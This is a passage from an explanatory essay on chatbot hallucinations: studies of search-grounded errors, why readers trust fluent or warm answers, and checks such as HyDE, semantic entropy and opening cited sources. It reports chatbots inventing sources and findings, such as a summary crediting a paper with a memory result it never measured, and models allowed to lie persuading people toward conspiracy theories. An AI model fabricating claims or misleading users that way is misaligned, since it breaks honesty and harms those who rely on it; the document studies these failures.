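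The version of Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark that Artificial Analysis runs now applies the same principle. It has 120 tasks, and three models judge the finished documents against the source files. Work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. An ordinary average would hide such an error behind the requirements the model met.

### Three kinds of error in an answer with sources

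An assistant with live search can link to real pages, which removes much of the need to invent references. It can still go wrong in three ways, each leading to a different kind of false answer.

- **An invented source.** The assistant attributes a claim to a page, statement or document that doesn't exist.
- **A real source that doesn't support the claim.** The assistant links to a genuine page about the Port Ansel lighthouse as evidence for who designed the boathouse.
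- **A source that supports a false claim.** The assistant correctly reports what a guidebook says, but the guidebook is wrong.

Only the first is always a fabrication in the sense used here. In the second, the assistant may have made up the claim or misread the page.

All three, or something close to them, appear in test results that Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, published in August 2026. A Gemini model falsely claimed that the City of York Council had published statements about the distress caused by displays of flags. Grok, xAI's chatbot, treated a real but unrelated Manchester City Council notice about a lease as evidence that preparations for a new government office had begun before an election. Another Gemini answer correctly rejected a rumour about Prince William and the mayor of London, but added that King Charles had intervened in the city's affairs. The links it gave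 for this claim led to the kind of fake news articles that Full Fact often debunks.

### What Full Fact's tests can show

From February 2026, Full Fact's reporters asked three Gemini models, Grok 4 and ChatGPT 5 about claims the reporters were about to check. They worded each question neutrally, as a reader might. After publishing each article, they asked again to see whether the models would find and use it.

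In the first five months, Full Fact identified 39 major errors, 33 before publication and 6 after. One entry in its list often covers several models. For example, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini 2.5 Pro all accepted a fake picture of a damaged Ryanair window as real, and that counts as one error. Counting each model separately gives more than 60 wrong answers. Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so neither figure gives an error rate.

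The claims were also unusually difficult. Reporters chose them because they were false or doubtful and already spreading, and in the first round no Full Fact fact-check was available. Most of the errors concerned the origin of a picture or video. OpenAI objected that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. That objection is fair, because a model that can't open a post has to guess what it shows. OpenAI and Google also said that the developer interface Full Fact used doesn't give the same results as their consumer products. Google added that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when the company tried them, though it did so after Full Fact had contacted it.

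The second round is more informative about search, because the correct answer was now on the web. All the models that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture corrected themselves. Grok and one Gemini model used Full Fact's articles to correct their answers about AI-generated images of the Earth, supposedly from the Artemis II moon mission, but two other Gemini models still called an image from the same set real. Grok withdrew a false quotation it had attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then said he was not the mayor.

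Full Fact has also started a benchmark with more ordinary questions. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff asked several leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and analysed the answers to 22 of the questions. The topics ranged from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. However, models repeatedly presented old figures or policies as current, and described rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

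Such answers may contain no invented information. The consumer organisation Which? found a similar case when it asked an open question about whether travel insurance is necessary. ChatGPT replied that it was mandatory for visits to the Schengen area, the group of European countries without internal border checks. The requirement applies to people who travel on a visa, and Which? says UK residents don't need one. A page about visa applications could support ChatGPT's sentence word for word but not apply to the person asking.

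### Tests on the news

Twenty-two public media organisations, including the BBC, ran the largest test of chatbots' answers about news, across 18 countries and 14 languages. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC released the study in October 2025. According to TechSpot's *BBC study finds AI chatbots still get news wrong*, the broadcasters gave chatbots access to their content and asked about specific stories. About 45 percent of the answers had problems.

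The broadcasters counted any significant problem, including poor sourcing, so a true answer could still fail. TechSpot's headline therefore overstates the result when it says assistants get the news wrong 45 percent of the time, and the figure isn't comparable with the share of wrong answers on AA-Omniscience. It is good evidence that access to reliable articles doesn't guarantee a reliable summary, at least for assistants from 2025. TechRadar's *Think you can trust ChatGPT and Gemini to give you the news?* cites an estimate that 7 percent of online news consumers, and 15 percent of those under 25, were using AI assistants for news that year.

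A different test suggests why search can increase the number of false answers. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, regularly asks ten leading chatbots about false claims that are circulating. The Decoder reports that between August 2024 and August 2025, the share of prompts the chatbots declined to answer fell from 31 percent to zero, while the share of answers that repeated the false claim rose from 18 to 35 percent. The remaining answers, which debunked the claim, must have risen from about 51 to 65 percent.

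The 31 points that used to be refusals became roughly 14 points of debunking and 17 points of false information, so the chatbots became both more useful and more misleading. The extra answers that Fable 5.1 gave compared with Fable 5 were also about half right. NewsGuard blames the polluted sources that chatbots now find on the web. However, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), developers had both connected the models to the web and updated them to decline fewer prompts that year. The figures can't separate the effects of these two changes.

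Results a year later were better. NPR, the American public radio network, worked with NewsGuard on questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread. Huo (2026) reports in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the chatbots, so someone who reads only the summary may get a less reliable answer than someone who asks a chatbot.

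### What live search fixes and what it leaves

Search helps most when the answer is on a good page and the assistant finds it. It can supply events from after the model's training and obscure facts that the model never stored or can't recall. In a study that Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* summarises, researchers asked models to judge political claims. Reasoning and ordinary web search were not enough. When the researchers instead supplied the most relevant summaries from a database of articles by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, the best system's score rose from 0.27 to 0.90. (The score, called macro F1, runs from 0 to 1 and gives each category of verdict equal weight.)

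They conclude that access to the right information limits the models more than their reasoning does. That seems right for this task, but the task was easy once the models had the evidence, because a professional had already investigated the claims in those articles and written a verdict. Few questions come with a professional's verdict, so 0.90 is closer to the best result search can produce than to a typical one.

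How good do the pages have to be? Amirshahi and colleagues' results on general health questions allow a rough estimate. If search returned a single page, and that page was correct with probability q, their figures for GPT-5 with a correct page and with a harmful one would give an accuracy, in percent, of:

98.7q + 43.4(1 − q)

This exceeds the 81.6 percent that GPT-5 reached without a page only if q is greater than about 0.69. With worse pages, GPT-5 would be more accurate answering from memory. Real assistants usually read several pages, so one bad page should affect them less. A weaker model would gain from search at a lower value of q because it is less accurate without a page.

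The quality of the pages also depends on what the assistant searches for, so it still needs some closed-book knowledge to choose a good query. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a question about MCP, which in software usually means the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other programs. A model that doesn't know this might search for "Multi Client Persistence" and write a well-sourced answer about the wrong thing. A vague question from the user causes much the same problem.

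An assistant with search still needs to recognize when it can't answer. If nobody recorded who designed the Port Ansel boathouse, even a perfect search engine can return only pages about other buildings. The assistant then sees Hale's name several times and has real links it could cite beside it, but it still has to say that it found no answer.

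## Why do readers believe fluent answers that are wrong?

If an assistant names Hale as the designer of the boathouse, few readers will know enough about Port Ansel to object. People who don't know a subject usually judge the source of a claim instead of the claim itself. Magnus discusses five ways they do this on the web and argues that none gives good reason to believe a chatbot.

### Five ways to judge a source

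People give more weight to a claim from an established authority, such as a medical journal, than to one from an anonymous post. Magnus argues that a chatbot can't be an authority, because it has a model of what people write but no separate model of the world they write about. On this view, telling it to answer truthfully only adds words to the prompt. The argument probably goes too far for current models, which contain signals that partly separate the questions they can answer from those they can't, but readers don't see those signals.

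Readers also judge answers by their style. Someone who writes like a physicist has usually spent years among physicists and learned some physics, so a person's command of the jargon is fair evidence of knowledge. A language model learns the jargon from its training text whether or not it has stored the relevant facts. Magnus concludes that an expert style is no reason to trust a chatbot.

Readers can also check whether the claim itself is plausible, but this helps only with rejecting answers, not with accepting them. Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, a little-known idea in philosophy, and it attributed the thesis to William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. The thesis's name shows that Popper and Lewis are wrong. If ChatGPT had instead named people called Rudner and Douglas, the answer would have sounded right but been no better supported. People usually signal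 when they are guessing, so a plausible statement made sincerely is some evidence that the claim is true. Magnus argues that a chatbot's tone provides no such evidence.

Readers can also test a source on matters they already know. This works fairly well with a person, because it would be a coincidence if the person's knowledge ended exactly where the reader's does. With a language model, the test questions can make an invented answer more likely. When Magnus asked ChatGPT about the thesis in a new conversation, it replied that it had no information. When he began instead with a related and much-discussed argument, it answered reasonably well, then produced several paragraphs about the thesis that were often badly wrong. Such tests also tend to make a model look more reliable than it is, because readers mostly know popular facts, which models recall better than rare ones.

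Finally, readers can compare several sources. Magnus thinks that asking a second chatbot, or the same one again, adds little, and that someone willing to consult ordinary sources could have started with them. He also expects most people won't bother.

### Do visible sources help?

Magnus's examples come from ChatGPT in 2023. An assistant that can search the web restores some of the missing cues. A link to a hospital's website lends an answer the hospital's authority, and five links suggest that several sources agree. But the assistant wrote the answer, and the linked page may not support it, so the reader has to open the link to get its full benefit.

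In an experiment reported in *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), people who wanted to check a chatbot's answer looked for their own pages and rarely opened the links it offered as evidence. The experiment gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with an answer from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 that had searched the web. The answers included working links, and a browser extension recorded which pages people visited. The chatbot's links made up only 1 percent of the ordinary web pages they opened, excluding chatbots and AI summaries. The design probably lowered this figure, because a button below the chatbot opened a Google search for the question.

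### Good prose, long explanations and confidence

Good writing can make up for errors when readers form an overall impression. Communication scientists at Radboud University found that users rated an eloquent AI system that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers, according to the university's research news page *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*.

The users may still have noticed the errors. If eloquence adds half a point to a rating and errors take half a point away, the two systems would get the same rating even if every user noticed the errors. Someone can also rate a system as fairly credible without believing all of its statements.

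In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed Americans questions with a model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. The models were GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. The researchers also computed the model's own confidence in each answer from its token probabilities.

In the Port Ansel example, the model's confidence in "Hale" is 46 percent for the lighthouse and 6 percent for the boathouse, but a reader sees only the name. Steyvers and colleagues use the term "calibration gap" for the difference between the reader's confidence and the model's. They also measured a "discrimination gap", which is how much better the model's probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones than readers' estimates do.

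Both gaps appeared when people read the models' ordinary explanations, and readers tended to overestimate how often the models were right. The choice of questions may explain part of this overestimate. The researchers selected questions to cover a wide range of model confidence, and the models got only 50 to 63 percent right. A reader who expected a chatbot to do as well as it does on everyday questions would have overestimated it, however the explanation was written.

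Steyvers and colleagues had language models write explanations of three different lengths, and the longer ones made readers more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. In the multiple-choice experiments, the model picked its answer before it wrote any explanation, so a longer explanation gave readers more apparent reasons for the answer, even though the model hadn't used those reasons to choose it.

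The researchers also had the models open their explanations with wording that expressed low, medium or high confidence. When this wording matched the model's internal confidence, both gaps narrowed. Magnus is therefore right that readers can ordinarily learn little from a chatbot's tone about whether it is guessing, but developers can change this. These models are old, and newer ones may express doubt more appropriately without such help.

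### Does a conversational tone make false answers more credible?

People may also trust an answer more when it reads like part of a conversation. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by communication researchers Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar. The 477 participants were told they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each submitted one of several sample prompts and received a false answer in either a more or a less conversational style. One false claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. People who got the more conversational version found the information more credible. Liao and Sundar think this is because conversation weakens people's usual assumption that machines lack intuition and human judgment.

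Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024) also found that people judged information more credible when it was presented as a conversation (*Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*). In Germany, researchers had 1,059 people read the same advice about nanoparticles in sunscreen, either all at once or as a chat that appeared gradually. Readers found the gradual version more credible, even when the advice came from a human scientist, so part of the effect may come from the chat format rather than from AI.

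Politeness seems to work differently. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, found that a chatbot's politeness helped people resist invented answers during a difficult quiz. This doesn't strictly contradict the other results, since a chatbot can be polite without being chatty, but it means we can't safely conclude that every friendly tone misleads people.

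Yazan and colleagues isolated the effect of warmth by having a chatbot rewrite neutral answers in a warmer style. The warm answers had the same content but began with "Amazing question!" and included emojis and emotional words. When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that a participant agreed with it were about twice as high with the warm version (e^0.72 ≈ 2.05). For example, if 35 percent of people agreed with a neutral wrong answer, about 52 percent would agree with a warm one.

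The researchers emphasise this effect on wrong answers, but the estimate for right answers was almost the same (e^0.66 ≈ 1.93) and only just missed statistical significance. Warmth seems to have made people agree more with the chatbot whether or not it was right. Warmth also didn't significantly lower people's accuracy on questions where the chatbot was wrong, perhaps because many of those who rejected its answer chose another wrong one.

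### What warnings do

Chatbots often carry a notice that they can make mistakes. In another German experiment on sunscreen, 508 people read a conversation with a fictional chatbot. Some of them saw a notice that its data sources were unknown and might be of poor quality. The notice had no significant effect on how trustworthy readers found the chatbot or how credible they found the information. Their existing attitude to chatbots mattered far more. Many participants don't seem to have taken in the notice, since 55 percent failed a question about whether they had been told about the data sources. But excluding them didn't change the result.

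Another experiment found that a warning does help. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write three answers to each of 54 questions: one true, one with a minor falsehood and one with a major falsehood. For the question of what colour the sun looks from space, the true answer was white, the minor falsehood was a "pale violet hue", and the major falsehood was neon green, described as a secret kept by space agencies. Each of 419 people rated 18 answers, six of each kind, from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). For about half the people, every answer came with a warning that it might contain inaccurate information. The table gives the average ratings.

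| Type of answer | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| True | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Minor falsehood | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Major falsehood | 2.56 | 2.30 |

The warning made people slightly more critical of false answers without making them doubt true ones. Even with the warning, people still rated minor falsehoods above the middle of the scale on average. People who saw the warning clicked "dislike" more often, but they were about as willing to share the answers as people who hadn't seen it.

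The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. ChatAI told people only true things about sunscreen, and in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues the warning had no effect on true answers either. The sunscreen result therefore doesn't show that notices fail to protect people from false answers.

All the answers in Liao and Sundar's study were false, yet a small warning icon did not reduce trust, possibly because each participant saw only one answer. Participants in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues saw 18, some of them absurd. A general warning may help people mainly when they can compare answers and pick out the odd ones. The false answers that Nahar and colleagues used were also easier to spot than most fabrications. A reader is more likely to doubt "Surprisingly, the sun looks violet" than "Hale designed the boathouse."

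Liao and Sundar also gave some participants a button for checking whether evidence supported the answer. One group could click it, and another had to click it to continue. Trust fell only among people who clicked. Nearly half of the participants checked when checking was available. People who choose to check may be more doubtful to begin with, so comparing those who clicked with those who didn't may exaggerate the button's effect. The experiment also can't show how the button affects trust in true answers, because it included none.

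### How often people check, and what they distrust

Most of these experiments asked for ratings or estimates, which may not match what people do when they need an answer. Yazan and colleagues observed what people did when the chatbot was set up to be wrong on three of their six questions. Participants earned a small bonus for each right answer and could use any other source.

Most of the 199 participants visited ordinary web pages either for all six questions (82 people) or for none (63 people), while the other 54 did so for some. Some of the 63 asked the chatbot further questions or consulted another AI tool, and only 13 percent of all participants used no source beyond the answer they were shown. People probably check less in everyday life, where they aren't paid to be right and don't have a search button next to the answer.

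People were no more likely to check a wrong answer than a right one. This fits what Steyvers and colleagues found about readers' estimates, since people who can't tell good answers from bad ones don't know which to check. Those who trusted chatbots more were less likely to visit other websites and more likely to ask the same chatbot more questions, like the lawyer who asked ChatGPT whether its cases were real. Yazan and colleagues treat this trust as something people had before the experiment, but they measured it afterwards, so some participants may have trusted chatbots less because they had just caught one making mistakes.

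The chatbot's answer strongly affected what people chose. By a rough calculation from the published statistical model, a typical participant had about a 70 percent chance of answering a typical question correctly when the chatbot was right, and about a 23 percent chance when it was wrong, compared with 25 percent for guessing among the four options.

Checking other websites was not linked to higher accuracy, but consulting other AI tools was, contrary to Magnus's view that a second chatbot adds little. This may be because the researchers had the chatbot give the most common misleading answer from the search results, so someone who searched the web was likely to see the same mistake. For example, one question asked which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The correct answer was a tigress from Champawat in India, but the chatbot's answer was the *Anopheles* mosquito, which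 is a group of species. Web searches would probably help more when the model had made up a name.

Distrust also led to errors. Some participants rejected right answers because they thought the questions were too hard for the chatbot. For each standard deviation increase in how hard a participant thought a question was for the chatbot, the odds of accepting a right answer fell by about four fifths (e^−1.55 ≈ 0.21). These participants also rejected more wrong answers, so they were more sceptical in general without being much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Feeling familiar with the topic made people more likely to accept the chatbot's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

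The larger sunscreen experiment found milder distrust. On average, people rated the source's trustworthiness 5.64 out of 7 when they thought it was a scientist and 5.11 when they thought it was a chatbot. The text was the same and all of it was correct, so the difference of about half a point came only from what people believed the source to be.

As models improve, rejecting right answers accounts for a larger share of readers' mistakes. Suppose a reader accepts eight in ten wrong answers and rejects one in ten right ones. If the chatbot is right half the time, as in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, the reader will accept 40 wrong answers and reject 5 right ones out of every 100. If it is right 90 percent of the time, the reader will accept 8 wrong answers and reject 9 right ones. Accepting a wrong answer may still do more harm, for instance when it concerns a drug dose.

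### Do false answers change what people believe?

A wrong choice in a quiz doesn't show that someone will go on believing the answer. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) measured belief itself in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans talked with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory, and allowed it to lie.

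The models changed average belief substantially whether they argued for a theory or against it, with no consistent advantage for the truth, although arguing against a theory more often produced a large change in a person's belief. People who heard arguments for the theory rated the model as more informative and collaborative than those who heard arguments against it, and ended up trusting AI more. A good rating from users is therefore poor evidence that an assistant told them the truth.

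These models were generating arguments meant to persuade people, which is different from inventing a boathouse designer in answer to a simple question. The false arguments became much less effective when the researchers told the model to use only accurate information, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote the theories. Later corrections also reversed the effect of the false arguments.

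## Which checks expose an invented answer?

Readers who can't recognise an invented answer by its style need evidence from outside it. They can search for pages on the topic themselves, ask the question again and compare the answers, or open the source the model cites.

### Asking for search terms instead of the answer

Someone who wants to know who designed the Port Ansel boathouse can ask a model which words an archive or a local historian would use for such a building. The model might suggest "lifeboat house", "slipway" and "harbour board minutes". They then search for these terms and read the results. Any answer they find comes from a page with an author and a date.

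This helps because people use very different words for the same thing. In *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987) studied the words people spontaneously chose for objects in five areas of computer use. In every area, the chance that two people favoured the same word was below 20 percent. A system that recognised only its designer's favourite word would fail 80 to 90 percent of the time in many common situations. Their remedy was a system that recognises many names for each thing. Durusau (2010), in *Topic Maps and the “Vocabulary Problem”*, quotes the researchers' estimate that this makes success three to five times as likely.

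Searching with several terms makes a user more likely to find the right page. If each of five terms had an independent one-in-five chance of matching the word on that page, at least one would match about 67 percent of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). Terms suggested by one model overlap, so the real gain is smaller. It is smaller still with a web search engine that already matches synonyms, but library catalogues and archives often match exact words.

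A wrong search term usually does little harm because it isn't a claim. If no archivist uses the suggested term, the search returns nothing useful and the user tries another. But a user who reads in the model's answer that Lindqvist designed the boathouse may believe it. A wrong term can do more harm if it names something real. For example, searching for "selective COX-2 inhibitors" to learn about ibuprofen returns good pages about other drugs.

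### Using an invented passage to find real ones

Some search systems have a model invent an answer on purpose. In *Precise Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval without Relevance Labels*, Gao, Ma and colleagues (2022) introduced a method called HyDE, short for "hypothetical document embeddings". A language model first writes several short passages that answer the question, with no concern for whether they are true. A second network, the encoder, turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The system averages these lists together with the list for the question itself:

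v = [f(d₁) + … + f(d_N) + f(q)] / (N + 1)

Here q is the question, d₁ to d_N are the invented passages, and f is the encoder. The system then returns the real documents whose lists are most similar to v and discards the invented passages.

An invented passage about the boathouse might say that Lindqvist built it in 1911 with a slate roof. The name and date are made up, but the passage still resembles a real page about a boathouse in a small harbour. Gao and colleagues expected the encoder to lose most of the false details when it compresses a passage into a fixed number of values.

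The researchers tested HyDE on several collections, including a set of web searches from 2019. They used nDCG@10, a measure from 0 to 100 that is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results. On the 2019 searches, the encoder alone scored 44.5, ordinary keyword search 50.6 and HyDE 61.3. A version of the encoder given extra training on human judgments of relevance scored slightly higher than HyDE, at 62.1. These scores show that the false details did limited harm, but not that the encoder removed them, because the researchers only measured which documents came back.

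HyDE also depends on the question having one meaning. If half the invented passages for "mercury density" describe the planet and half the metal, their average may not be close to good pages about either. Gao and colleagues left ambiguous questions to later research.

### How good are model-written queries?

Later tests of model-written queries are less encouraging. *A Reproducibility Study of LLM-Based Query Reformulation* (Bigdeli, Incesu and colleagues, 2026) compared ten methods for rewriting or extending a query with a model, using four models and nine collections. Several methods reliably improved keyword search, but with search engines based on neural networks the gains often shrank or turned into losses, possibly because those engines already allow for related words. Larger models did not consistently write better queries than smaller ones.

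Many of the words that models add to search queries have no support in the documents people need. In *Tracing and Taming Hallucinated Terms via Subsequence-Association Filtering and Breadth-Aware Selection*, Jaiswal, Uprety and Tiwari (2026) found that HyDE added about 87 terms per query, of which 57 had no support in any document that assessors had judged relevant. Their own filter kept about ten terms, four of them unsupported, and ranked documents about as well. They conclude that a system can remove unsupported terms without measurably worsening its rankings. But on the four collections they pooled for this comparison, the original query with nothing added scored 41.0, compared with 39.9 for HyDE and 40.4 for the filter. Removing the unsupported terms did no measurable harm partly because the additions as a whole had achieved so little. An unsupported term also isn't necessarily false,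 since a correct synonym can count as unsupported if none of the judged documents uses it.

*LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries* has the most relevant results for someone with an obscure question. Abe, Takeoka and colleagues (2025) sorted web queries by whether the model could answer them itself. The table shows how GPT-3.5's additions to the queries changed a keyword search engine's nDCG@10 score.

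| What the model wrote | Queries it couldn't answer | Queries it could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Related keywords | −0.9 | +2.6 |
| A passage answering the query | −0.6 | +5.2 |
| A rewording of the query | +0.1 | +1.8 |

Having the model write an answer improved search results most when the model knew the subject, and made them slightly worse when it didn't. Abe and colleagues attribute the harm to wrong names, because answers to "who" or "what" questions usually contain a name and search engines give names a lot of weight. "How" questions were less affected. Rewording the query was the safest method on unfamiliar topics because it requires the least knowledge. This suggests asking a model for other words for the things in the question rather than names that might be the answer.

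When a query contained a name with at least four possible meanings, the additions mostly helped to find documents about the most popular meaning, and helped less or did harm with the rarer ones. A user who wants the less famous of two places called Port Ansel should say which one before asking for terms.

In all these tests, software passed the model's words straight to the search engine. A reader can look at the results and drop a bad term, so a wrong suggestion would probably harm their search less than it harmed the searches in these tests.

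For a systematic review, which tries to find every study on a question, medical librarians may spend weeks on one query that joins terms with AND, OR and NOT. In *Reassessing Large Language Model Boolean Query Generation for Systematic Reviews*, Wang, Scells and colleagues (2025) had ten models write such queries for PubMed, a database of medical research. The human queries found 84 percent of the relevant studies, and the best model, OpenAI's o1, found 65 percent. GPT-3.5 found up to 51 percent, compared with at most 15 percent in an earlier test. The researchers think the improvement came largely from checking each query and having the model replace any that were malformed and would have retrieved nothing. *Generative artificial intelligence use in evidence synthesis*, a review of three other studies, reports that models found an average of only 13 percent of the relevant studies.

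Missing a third of the studies would ruin a systematic review, but a reader checking one fact needs only one good page. The queries o1 wrote may be better than the librarians' for that purpose. About 11 percent of the records its queries returned were relevant, compared with 2 percent for the librarians'.

### Asking again and comparing the answers

An invented answer often changes when someone repeats the question, as when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) measured this variation to find answers that are wrong and depend on the random draw of tokens. For example, one model given the same instructions each time sometimes named the right target of the cancer drug sotorasib and sometimes a similar but wrong one.

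Their method has the model answer a question ten times, groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, which a second model judges. In the simplest version, the probability p of a meaning is the share of answers in its group, and the semantic entropy is:

SE = −Σ p ln p

The sum runs over the groups. Suppose someone asks "Who designed the Port Ansel lighthouse?" ten times and gets these invented results:

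| Meaning | Answers | p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hale designed it | 5 | 0.5 | 0.347 |
| Moreau designed it | 3 | 0.3 | 0.361 |
| Lindqvist designed it | 1 | 0.1 | 0.230 |
| Okafor designed it | 1 | 0.1 | 0.230 |

The semantic entropy is about 1.17. It would be zero if all ten answers meant the same, and 2.30 (ln 10) if each named a different person, as they might for the boathouse. Grouping by meaning is essential because "Hale", "It was Hale" and "The engineer Hale designed it" give the same answer in different words. A program that compared only the wording could count ten different answers and report 2.30 even if all ten named Hale.

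Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on trivia, general knowledge, biology, real search questions and maths, using models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families. When they compared a random wrong answer with a random right one, the wrong answer had the higher semantic entropy about 79 percent of the time. Ordinary entropy, which ignores meaning, was higher for the wrong answer 69 percent of the time, and guessing would identify the wrong answer 50 percent of the time. High semantic entropy is therefore a useful warning but far from reliable, and the models tested are now several generations old.

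Some false alarms come from how the method groups answers by meaning. When a model gave the launch date of BSkyB's digital television service as "1998" in one answer and "1 October 1998" in others, the method treated these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer.

For longer texts, the researchers had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people and split them into 150 claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The method also exposed many false claims, and a user can apply it by hand. For example, if a long answer includes the claim that Hale moved to Port Ansel in 1904, the user can open a new conversation and ask when Hale moved there, without mentioning 1904.

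### Why agreement isn't proof

In the example above, the most common answer was the right one. If the question says "architect" instead of "designed", Moreau becomes the most probable name, and a typical set of ten answers might be five for Moreau, three for Hale and one each for the other two. The semantic entropy is again 1.17, but now the most common answer is wrong. Semantic entropy measures how spread out the answers are, so it can't show which one is true.

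A model can also repeat the same error every time. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method misses mistakes a model has learned from its training text, such as common misconceptions. Similarly, *An Information–Theoretic Model of Abduction for Detecting Hallucinations in Explanations* points out that a model can give an explanation with high statistical confidence even though the explanation doesn't hold.

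Agreement between repeated answers still makes an answer more likely to be true. Suppose a model is asked 100 obscure questions, three times each, and gets 50 right. It gives the same answer all three times for 45 of the questions it gets right and 15 of those it gets wrong. An answer given all three times is then right 75 percent of the time (45/60), up from 50 percent, but one in four is still wrong. These figures are invented, and the real ones depend on how many of a model's errors are arbitrary.

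Asking a second company's model exposes errors that only the first model makes. It is less useful for catching errors that are common on the web, because both models learned from much of the same text, and assistants that search the web may read the same inaccurate page. In Full Fact's tests, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini all accepted a fake picture of a damaged Ryanair window as real.

Asking a question more than once is useful because, if the answers disagree, the user knows to look elsewhere. Rewording the question works better than repeating it word for word, since some software always picks the most probable token and would return the same answer. But the user shouldn't simply adopt the most common answer, since majority voting over rewordings left GPT-4.1's accuracy on SimpleQA almost unchanged.

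### When the model does the rewording itself

Faghih and colleagues tested a prompt on part of SimpleQA that told the model to write several paraphrases of the question, use them to understand what the user meant, and give a single final answer. The prompt also told the model to say so if it didn't know. The table gives the results in percent.

| Model | Right, before → after | Wrong, before → after | Abstained, before → after |
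|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9.2 → 12.3 | 39.5 → 68.2 | 51.3 → 19.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4 → 41.8 | 50.0 → 50.2 | 10.6 → 8.0 |
| GPT-4o | 20.9 → 18.4 | 25.5 → 18.9 | 53.6 → 62.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.0 → 5.8 | 39.2 → 54.0 | 56.7 → 40.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0 → 2.0 | 3.7 → 10.8 | 95.3 → 87.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5 → 1.1 | 2.4 → 21.8 | 97.2 → 77.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.7 → 4.0 | 48.3 → 76.3 | 49.0 → 19.7 |

The method raised the share of both right and wrong answers for six of the seven models. Faghih and colleagues conclude that it improves performance for those six, but for five of them wrong answers rose far more than right ones, so the method mostly made those five guess. GPT-3.5, for example, abstained on 32 fewer questions in every 100, and only about three of the extra answers were right.

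If a right answer adds one point and a wrong answer subtracts one, GPT-3.5's score per 100 questions fell from about −30 to −56. GPT-4o, the only model the researchers count as a failure, improved from −4.6 to −0.5 because it abstained more often. Only GPT-4.1 gave more right answers with almost no increase in wrong ones.

The instruction to give a final answer came last in the prompt and may have outweighed the earlier permission to say "I don't know", though the experiment can't show whether it did. The method also hides any disagreement between answers, which is what makes repeated asking useful. When the model does everything in one reply, the user sees only one name instead of the three different names they could see by asking the reworded questions separately.

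### Asking the model whether it is sure

Models do have some information about whether their answers are right, but an ordinary user can't easily get at it. Terven and colleagues used a method known as P(True). The software shows the model a question with a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true, and reads the scores for the tokens "True" and "False". If z is the first score minus the second, the model's raw probability that the answer is right is:

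p = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

This number is often badly scaled, so the researchers replaced z with αz + β and chose α and β to fit the results on 500 questions with known answers. For example, z = 3 gives a raw probability of 95 percent. With illustrative values of α = 0.5 and β = −1, the corrected probability is 62 percent. Even after such a correction, 23 percent of the answers that passed this filter on TriviaQA were wrong.

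Chatbot users don't see these scores and don't have 500 test questions to correct them with, so they can only ask the model how confident it is. Earlier research that Terven and colleagues review found that the confidence models state in words is often too high. In the biography experiment, asking GPT-4 whether a claim was likely to be true exposed fewer false claims than comparing fresh answers did. Asking "Are you sure?" also challenges the model, and on the nursing exam, challenges made GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro abandon more right answers than wrong ones.

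### Opening the source

Opening the cited source is the most direct check, because whether the page exists doesn't depend on what the model writes. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude in April to summarise a paper Illingworth had co-written. According to the summary, the paper had proved that poetry improves memory by 27 percent. The paper actually analyses poems about environmental change from workshops with two community groups, and it doesn't measure memory. Illingworth could spot the error at once, but says that with anyone else's paper the summary alone would have given no sign of it.

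Illingworth now asks the model for the title, author, year and link behind every number or statement worth repeating, along with the exact sentence that supports it. The reader can search the page for that sentence in seconds, and Illingworth estimates that checking a figure this way takes about two minutes. The model can invent the source and the quotation too, so the request only gives the reader something to check.

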